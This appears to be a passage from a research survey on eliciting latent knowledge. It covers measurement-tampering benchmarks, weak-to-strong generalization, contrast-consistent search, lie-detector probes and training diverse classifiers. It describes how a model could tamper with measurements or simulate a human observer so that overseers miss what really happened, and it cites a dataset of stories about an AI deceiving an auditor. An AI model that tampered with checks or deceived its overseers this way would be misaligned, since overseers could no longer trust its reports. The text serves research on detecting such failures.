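Christiano and colleagues focus on the version with perfect labels because they see several ways to deal with mistakes. Designers could penalise an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is better. They could also train a second AI system to point out how the person might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. If training favoured the translator when the labels were perfect, it would also tolerate some mistakes. If the translator had an advantage of 2,000 bits, the compression argument would allow about 310 predictable mistakes among 10,000 labels, but only about 80 among a billion, because rarer mistakes take more bits each to specify. A method that needs fewer labels can therefore tolerate a much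 higher rate of mistakes.

Better labels can also separate the reporters. One proposal is for a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. A reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right, but could still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. AI systems could help people understand more, though Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always keep up with what a predictor learns by gradient descent.

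### Measurements that can be fooled

One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* recreates the vault scenario in short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, and other lines of code protect or rob the vault. Three measurements then check the maximum hardness of the vault's contents, their maximum shine, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three checks if it leaves a hard rock in the vault and rewrites the checks for shine and description.

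Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. Training uses the measurements but not the truth. This setup reproduces both versions of the argument, because the measurements are a fully redundant proxy in the trusted part, and the only available labels in the untrusted part follow the proxy.

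The researchers score each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance. The simple baselines fine-tune a language model to predict the measurements, using either the trusted examples or all of them. Most of the other methods train a probe, a small classifier, on the activations of a model that has learned to predict the measurements. One probe learns to recognise examples whose measurements disagree, since partly successful tampering may resemble fully successful tampering. Another learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that the fake positives will look least like the trusted ones. A third method removes the direction in the activations that separates all-positive examples from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted examples.

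| Dataset | Fake positives in training data | AUROC for predicting whether all measurements are positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that guard a diamond | 8% | 0.93 | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor | 13% | 0.91 | Three probes beat the baselines but stayed far from perfect |
| Texts rewritten under certain conditions | 2% | 0.75 | Two probes beat the baselines |
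| Functions checked by test cases | 4.5% | 0.80 | The baselines did best |

The stories give the clearest evidence of a neglected signal. A probe trained on the true labels separated real from fake positives almost perfectly, but an ordinary probe trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning it usually ranked fake positives above real ones. The failure on functions is harder to interpret because the model predicted the test results poorly, so it may not have represented whether a function was correct.

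The researchers wrote the tampering into the data instead of training a model to tamper. They also used the true labels to decide which methods to feature in the paper. Designers who didn't know when tampering had occurred couldn't do this.

### Students that do better than their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens when labels contain an overseer's errors. They trained a small language model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task, and used its predictions as labels for a larger model, the student. They then measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and a large model trained on correct labels the student had closed:

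$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one image experiment, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2%, and the model trained on correct labels 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the gap between the supervisor and that model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of that gap.

On 22 language tasks, students generally recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered anywhere from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on the models. On the reward-modelling data used for ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10%. Reward modelling is the task closest to training a learned oversight signal, and Burns and colleagues don't know why students did so much worse on it than on the language tasks.

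The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Adding a loss that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when the labels contradicted them, reduced this copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

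### Why the truth could be easier to learn

These results support a reply to Christiano and colleagues. A pretrained model may already represent whether an answer is true before it sees any of the overseer's labels. If so, training on the labels only has to pick out that feature. To copy the overseer's errors, the model also has to learn where the overseer goes wrong, which may depend on many details of what the overseer doesn't know. The truth would then be easier to learn than the overseer's judgement.

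The compression argument shows how much protection this could give. Suppose a supervisor is wrong 20% of the time and describing its errors takes 20,000 bits more than describing the truth. Learning the errors saves 0.72 bits per label, so it shortens the total description only after about 27,700 labels. A student trained on fewer would do better than its supervisor, even though copying the supervisor would fit the labels better.

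Some of Burns and colleagues' findings fit this account. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to do so. Fine-tuning on the supervisors' flawed labels also made the truth easier to decode, raising the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels from 72% to 78%. In the image experiment, the student's pretraining had used no class labels, so its advantage can't have come from seeing the correct answers in advance.

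The reply depends on the errors being hard to learn, which Burns and colleagues also tested. In one experiment, the supervisor was a linear classifier that used some of the features available to the student, so the student could copy it exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced these predictable errors with random ones at the same rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In another experiment, they put all the errors on the longest prompts, and the student learned these errors much faster than a weak model's natural ones.

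Human errors may be easier for a language model to predict than a small model's errors. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including common misconceptions, but pretraining gives them no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of a small language model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may therefore make the problem look easier than it will be when people supervise more capable models.

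Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, that ordinary students often did worse than their supervisors when the data changed. Their remedy, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, beat other methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the supervisor's label differently depending on whether the student already knows the answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which labels to trust, and cites earlier findings that students still fall short of models trained on correct labels.

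*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, with the quality given as an input, and then asking for behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could draw on knowledge that no single evaluator has. But if every evaluator in training misses the same kind of tampering, the data fit extrapolation either to an evaluator who sees the truth or to a very careful one who still misses the tampering.

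### Probes that find the most prominent feature

If the overseer's labels are the problem, designers might try to find the truth without them. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, gives a language model each claim twice, once marked as true and once as false, and trains a probe on the two sets of activations. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

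The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both. A probe that detects truth gives probabilities of 1 and 0 for a true claim, and 0 and 1 for a false one, so its loss is zero. But a probe that detects whether a character named in the prompt agrees with the claim, or any other yes-or-no property of the claim, also has a loss of zero. Training may therefore produce a probe for whichever of these properties the activations represent most strongly, whether or not it is truth.

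Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2023 with characters' opinions and irrelevant words added to prompts. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested more methods on more realistic data. For each maths problem, a language model had to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The researchers chose one of the two solutions at random and stated that a character agreed with it, added punctuation to it, or changed its tense. The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2.

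Another experiment used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method still gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The same was true of probes trained on correct labels for an easier task, judging which of two numbers was larger. Combining many probes helped in some tests but not reliably.

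In these experiments, the prominent features were uncorrelated with the truth, so errors in the labels can't explain the failures. The failures are evidence against the reply that truth is generally the easiest feature for a pretrained model to find. However, the experiments used a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which answered without reasoning first, and they didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model.

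*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for logically consistent labels that a language model can predict from one another. The method did no better than chance when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, since nothing in the task pointed the model to that preference. The paper also shows that consistent labels can be wrong. Five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples.

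Designers who know the truth in some cases can choose training examples that rule out particular proxies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training data for a probe that should detect false statements. Some examples use negation to form true but unusual statements, such as that a Russian city is not in South Africa. Others include an instruction to answer a chemistry question incorrectly, and the correct answer is labeled honest even though it disobeys the instruction. A probe that detected only likely wording or obedience would get many of these examples wrong. This method works only for proxies the designers have thought of.

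### Training several predictors to disagree

We can also look for alternatives to a proxy without first knowing what the proxy is. Suppose every smiling face in the training images has a red bar beneath it and every frowning face has a blue one. An ordinary network would probably learn the colours. We could instead train two classifiers to fit the labels but disagree with each other on new, unlabelled images, some of which show a smile with a blue bar or a frown with a red one. If one classifier uses the colour, the other can disagree with it by using the expression.

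Lee, Yao and Finn do this with a network that has several outputs. Their loss penalises the mutual information between the outputs on unlabelled data, which measures how much one output reveals about another. For outputs a and b, it is

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In a set of 100 unlabelled images, with 25 of each combination of expression and colour, two outputs that both follow the colour have a mutual information of 1 bit, because each determines the other. If one follows the colour and the other the expression, their mutual information is zero. Simply rewarding disagreement would work less well, because the second output could learn to give the opposite of the first on every unlabelled image, which would also give a mutual information of 1 bit.

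The method needs unlabelled data in which the two features don't always occur together. If every new smile also had a red bar, the method would have no basis for separating the expression from the colour. It also needs enough outputs, because with only two, one might learn the colour of the bar and the other an irrelevant feature of the background. Finally, the intended signal must be learnable from the training data, which was the difficulty with the cars and trucks.

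Someone then has to choose between the classifiers. If there are two, labelling one image on which they disagree, such as a smile above a blue bar, is enough. Concept extrapolation applies the same idea to goals. In CoinRun, a method could use unlabelled levels to find two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, and a person could then say which was intended.

This choice is easy for faces and coins because a person can see the right answer. In the vault, the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the footage misleads people, so a person who judged by the footage would choose the simulator. Designers would need a way to find out what happened in at least a few of these cases without relying on the footage.

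They could also leave the disagreement unresolved and reject any plan for which even one reporter's answer is that the diamond is gone. This would reject some good plans and would help only if at least one reporter were a direct translator. One family of proposals in the contest was meant to ensure this by giving each reporter a different random part of the predictor's activations, in the hope that some parts would support translation but not simulation. The Alignment Research Center replied that simulation may need far fewer activations than translation, in which case almost any part large enough for a translator would also be large enough for a simulator.
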